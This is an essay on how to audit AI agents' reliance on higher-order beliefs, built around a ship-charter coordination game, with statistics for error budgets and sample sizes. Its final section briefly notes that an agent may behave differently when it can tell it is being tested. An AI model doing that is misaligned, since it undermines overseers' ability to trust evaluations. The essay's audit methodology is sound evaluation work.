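A system can rely on higher-order beliefs because its rules require them, or because its agents use them anyway. An auditor can check the rules by analyzing them but has to check the agents by experiment.

As a running example, suppose three companies' agents decide at the same time whether to charter a ship together. If all three join, each gains 1. An agent that joins loses 1.2 if anyone stays out, and an agent that stays out gets 0. The platform tells its customers that agents 1 and 2 have guarantees, which pay them 1.3 if they join and the charter falls through. Agent 3 has no guarantee, so it is the only one that can lose by joining.

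### Checking the rules

The auditor first writes down the game the agents actually play, which may differ from the published one. The description includes the owners' instructions, what each agent can see, any messages or side payments, and whether the same agents will meet again. The auditor might find, for example, a clause that cancels agent 2's guarantee if agent 1 stays out.

The next step is to apply Börgers and Li's test, which the system fails. The clause leaves agent 2 with the narrower guarantee described earlier, so agent 3 cannot predict agent 2 without knowing what agent 2 expects of agent 1. The system passes if the platform deletes the clause.

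A pass means the agents don't need higher-order beliefs. They may still use them, for instance because they misread the rules or doubt that the guarantor will pay.

### Changing only the beliefs

To find out, the auditor runs agent 3 many times with the same rules and payoffs, varying only whether agent 3 is told in its prompt that agent 2 expects it to join or to stay out. Both versions of the prompt should add that agent 2 got this expectation from a randomly chosen forecast. Otherwise, agent 3 might reasonably suspect that agent 2 knows something bad about the charter.

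*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) contains prompts that an auditor could use as a template. Two players, a tailor and a surgeon, win if they pick the same word from a list such as "bicycle, scalpel, fabric, stitches". In one version, each knows who the other is, and both know this. In another, the tailor knows about the surgeon, but the surgeon does not know who the tailor is. The payoffs are the same in both versions. However, both players' prompts differ between the versions, so either player could be responsible for a change in their success rate. An auditor should change only one agent's prompt and record that agent's choices.

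The auditor also needs to vary what the others believe about each other. With the faulty clause, agent 2 should join if it is sure of agent 1, whatever it expects of agent 3. A test that varied only beliefs about agent 3 could therefore miss the fault.

As a control, the auditor changes agent 2's objective so that its owner has another offer, worth 2 if agent 2 stays out. Agent 2 will then stay out, and so should agent 3. If agent 3 joins anyway, the auditor can conclude little from its lack of response to the other statements, because it may join every time without considering its partners.

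| Statement in agent 3's prompt | Best choice with full guarantees | Best choice with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 expects agent 3 to stay out | Join | Join, if agent 2 trusts agent 1 |
| Agent 2 expects agent 1 to stay out | Join | Stay out |
| Agent 2 gains 2 by staying out | Stay out | Stay out |

The auditor should give similar statements to agents 1 and 2. With full guarantees, both agents should join in every case, even when a partner's objective changes.

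Another control keeps the facts the same and changes only the wording, because wording alone can shift a model's choices. In a game where players had to choose the same option, *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that shuffling the order of the options lowered success by 10.5 percentage points on average. Hayler and colleagues renamed the light signals in their cat-and-dog game from "on" and "off" to "red" and "blue", and GPT models then removed the wall more often. If rewording changes agent 3's choices as much as the belief statements do, the auditor cannot attribute the effect of those statements to beliefs.

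The auditor should score a system's choices, not its explanations. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models to match or differ from a partner's answer to prompts such as "name a city". Telling the models that the partner was an identical copy or "another person" considerably changed what they wrote about the partner, but on average had little effect on how often their answers matched. By contrast, GPT-5.2 almost stopped removing the wall in the cat-and-dog game when it was given a similar statement.

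An auditor should ask an agent about its beliefs only after it has made its choice, because asking earlier can change the choice. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option in a repeated coordination game. Asking it to predict its partner's move before choosing improved coordination significantly.

Stating a belief in the prompt may also exaggerate its importance, since the models Sobotka and colleagues tested followed their beliefs more closely when the prompt stated them. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) supplies favourable beliefs in its prompts, and so treats success as evidence that a model can carry out a plan given those beliefs. To learn whether agent 3 would form such beliefs itself, the auditor can replace the stated belief with records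 of agent 2's past decisions.

### Repeating the test with unfamiliar partners

Agent 3 chooses without seeing what its partners do, so an unfamiliar partner cannot affect its choice unless agent 3 knows something about that partner. But the partner affects whether agent 3's expectations are correct, so the auditor should run all the tests on every model that might fill any of the three roles, and then let different models play together.

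Tests with a single model can overstate how well agents coordinate. In a Stag Hunt without messages, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found 52 percent cooperation among agents from one model family but none among agents from four families. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded matching answers, copies of one model agreed 72 percent of the time on average, compared with 31 percent for people. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies.

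A few partners may not be representative either. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites a benchmark by Affonso in which cooperation varied by a factor of 48 across 25 models and 38 games. If the platform lets customers bring any model, the auditor should at least include models from several developers and hold some back for a final check after the platform has finished adjusting its prompts.

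### How many errors the agents can tolerate

As in the Stag Hunt, Agent 3 should join if the probability that all its partners join is at least 6/11.

Now suppose that n agents have to join and all but one have full guarantees. If each guaranteed agent stays out by mistake with independent probability e, the remaining agent should join if

(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 6/11.

The second column of the table gives the highest error rate that satisfies this condition. In the third column, a single random draw decides half of the time whether all the partners err, and otherwise they err independently. In the last column, either all the partners err or none do.

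| Agents in the project | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 26% | 34% | 45% |
| 5 | 14% | 24% | 45% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 15% | 45% |

In the school-ranking tests described earlier, up to a quarter of the models' rankings contained a mistake. If the agents' errors were independent, the same error rate here would be just low enough for three agents but far too high for ten.

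The limits on error also depend on the stakes. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), one version of the Stag Hunt would allow a single partner to err up to 33 percent of the time, and another up to 25 percent. In a team task from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), an agent should make the costly contribution only if it is more than 90 percent sure that its partner will too. The partner's error rate must therefore stay below 10 percent, or below about 5 percent each if two independent partners had to contribute.

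Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. These results come from exam questions and forecasts, so they may not apply to decisions about joining a project. An auditor can instead count how often all the partners join in the same run and compare that rate with 6/11.

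If this is impractical, the auditor can test each partner separately and use the limit for independent errors, which is the strictest in the table. To show with 95 percent confidence that a partner errs less than 6.5 percent of the time, the auditor needs 45 independent runs without an error, or more if any errors occur.

### How many runs the audit needs

The error budget helps the auditor decide how small a change the belief test must detect. In a five-agent project, partners with independent errors can each err up to 14 percent of the time. If they normally err 10 percent of the time and a belief statement raises that rate to 15 percent, the agent without a guarantee should no longer join.

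The number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, which is the probability of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise from 10 to 15 percent, the formula gives 683. A slightly more exact version gives 686, so the auditor should plan for roughly 690 runs with each statement.

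Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 percent would take about 3,800 runs per condition, while a dozen would be enough to detect a drop from 75 to 5 percent, like GPT-5.2's in the cat-and-dog game.

These numbers assume independent runs, but repeating the same prompt often produces nearly the same answer. In *Engineering Simplicity*, about 40 percent of the bidding plans in the main analysis were exact duplicates. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, recalculated their confidence intervals to allow for similarity between related runs, which made the intervals about four times as wide for a typical model. With intervals 4.1 times as wide, 690 runs would give only about as much precision as 41 independent ones.

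The remedy is to vary the companies, cargo and amounts of money, and to test each scenario with both belief statements. Comparing the two answers within each scenario removes much of the variation between scenarios. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used paired prompts to look for biases that models did not mention. With 766 to 2,500 pairs, it reported effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points, although a third of the confidence intervals included zero. Repeating each scenario a few times also helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller in which sampling more answers per question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percent.

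A real difference may exist even when a test finds no significant one. Suppose a partner stays out in 69 of 690 independent runs with one statement and in 76 of 690 with the other. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2.2 to 4.2 points. The auditor should report this interval because it shows that a rise of 4 points is still plausible.

A null result can mean little if the sample is too small. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memories change between models, observed a difference of 0.009, but with 172 pairs it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. It therefore could not distinguish between no effect and one too small for the sample to detect.

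To claim that beliefs have no important effect, the auditor has to choose a margin in advance, meaning the smallest shift that would matter, and then show that the true shift is probably smaller. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin its data support. In the example above, that margin would be about 3.7 points, which the auditor could compare with the 4 points left in the error budget.

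### Measuring how deeply a model can reason

A model might ignore statements about higher-order beliefs because it doesn't need them or because it can't work out what they imply. A separate test of reasoning depth can help distinguish these explanations.

Most games are unsuitable for such a test because different depths of reasoning lead to the same action. In the A-or-B game described earlier, a ToM-2 agent that sees only its partner's last choice acts just like a ToM-0 agent. Zhang and Sarkar find the same problem in a negotiation over a pool of items. If a level-0 agent claims some of the items, a level-1 agent's best response is to claim the rest. A level-2 agent then responds to the level-1 agent by claiming the same items as the level-0 agent.

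The auditor also can't measure an agent's full depth of reasoning with a strategically simple mechanism. In the charter with full guarantees, every agent that reasons at level 2 or above joins, so joining doesn't show how far beyond level 2 an agent reasons. The auditor therefore has to measure depth in a different game.

Zhang and Sarkar require every level up to some maximum to have a different best action. In their new game, five players sit in a ring, and each picks a number from 1 to 20. Each player gets its own number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's number and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores its neighbours and picks 20. A level-1 player expects 20 from both neighbours and picks 17, which earns 27. The best actions for levels 0 to 9 are

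20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13.

The jump from 11 to 18 helps identify a model that has only learned to subtract 3. If both neighbours pick 11, picking 18 earns 21 points, while picking 20 earns 20 and picking 8 earns 18. A model that only subtracts 3 will pick 8, which does not match any level.

The researchers also adapted three familiar games. In the 11–20 game, players request money and get a bonus for slightly undercutting their opponent. In the all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid. In the Nash demand game, players claim shares of a prize. The best action in these games changes by a constant amount at almost every level, so a system might answer correctly by extending a pattern.

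The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents of levels 0 to 9. In some runs, the prompt described how the opponent reasoned. In others, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices. The table shows how often the models chose the correct action. The last column covers all four models and uses the least random sets of past choices.

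| Game | Reasoning described, Claude | Reasoning described, other models | Past choices only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20, modified | 49.0% | 88.5–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| All-pay auction | 54.0% | 87.5–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Nash demand | 49.0% | 83.5–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring | 41.1% | 71.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |

Given a description, most of the models could follow long chains of reasoning, even in the unfamiliar ring game. When the correct depth was above 4, Claude usually stopped one step short, although its individual steps were correct. The prompts also began naming the opponent's level directly at that point, so the change in wording may have contributed to the error.

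When the models had to infer the opponent's level from its behaviour, all four did much worse in the all-pay auction and the Nash demand game. In the ring game, Claude improved to 61.1 percent, while the other three did worse. When they saw only past choices, the models did better if they wrote in their reasoning that the opponent was thinking about their choice. Claude reasoned this way in only 6 percent of runs, and its accuracy was 40 percent in those runs and 19 percent in the rest. This does not show that such reasoning caused the higher accuracy, because it may have been more common in the easier games.

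These results suggest that if such models ignored an explicit statement in the charter audit, it would probably not be because they couldn't understand it. But they might fail to infer the same belief from agent 2's past decisions. The prompts also told the models to act as rational game-theory players and think step by step, so the scores measure what the models can do when asked, and they may do less in ordinary use.

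### What the audit can miss

An agent may change after the audit because its developer updates the model, its owner rewrites its instructions, or it learns from earlier charters. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that cooperation differs between generations of models as well as between developers, so the platform should repeat the audit after every model update.

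Even an unchanged model may behave differently in long interactions. Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between changes in models' internal beliefs and the changes probability theory prescribes. It fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of simple two-action games and by turn 3 of their poker and secret-word games, a decline that a test with only one decision would not reveal.

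An agent may also act differently if it can tell that it is being tested. The auditor can make test prompts as similar to real ones as possible, but cannot rule out this effect. The auditor also cannot test every belief that might matter. For example, an agent that ignores what agent 2 expects may still respond to a rumour about what agent 2 thinks agent 1 has heard.

The platform should therefore keep checking after deployment. This is easy in the charter example, because agents 1 and 2 should always join as long as their objectives are as assumed. If either stays out, it has made a mistake or its objective has changed, and the platform can compare how often this happens with the error budget. The guarantor's payments are also a useful warning, since it pays only when an agent has stayed out. But it pays nothing if agents 1 and 2 both stay out, so the platform also has to record the agents'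 choices.
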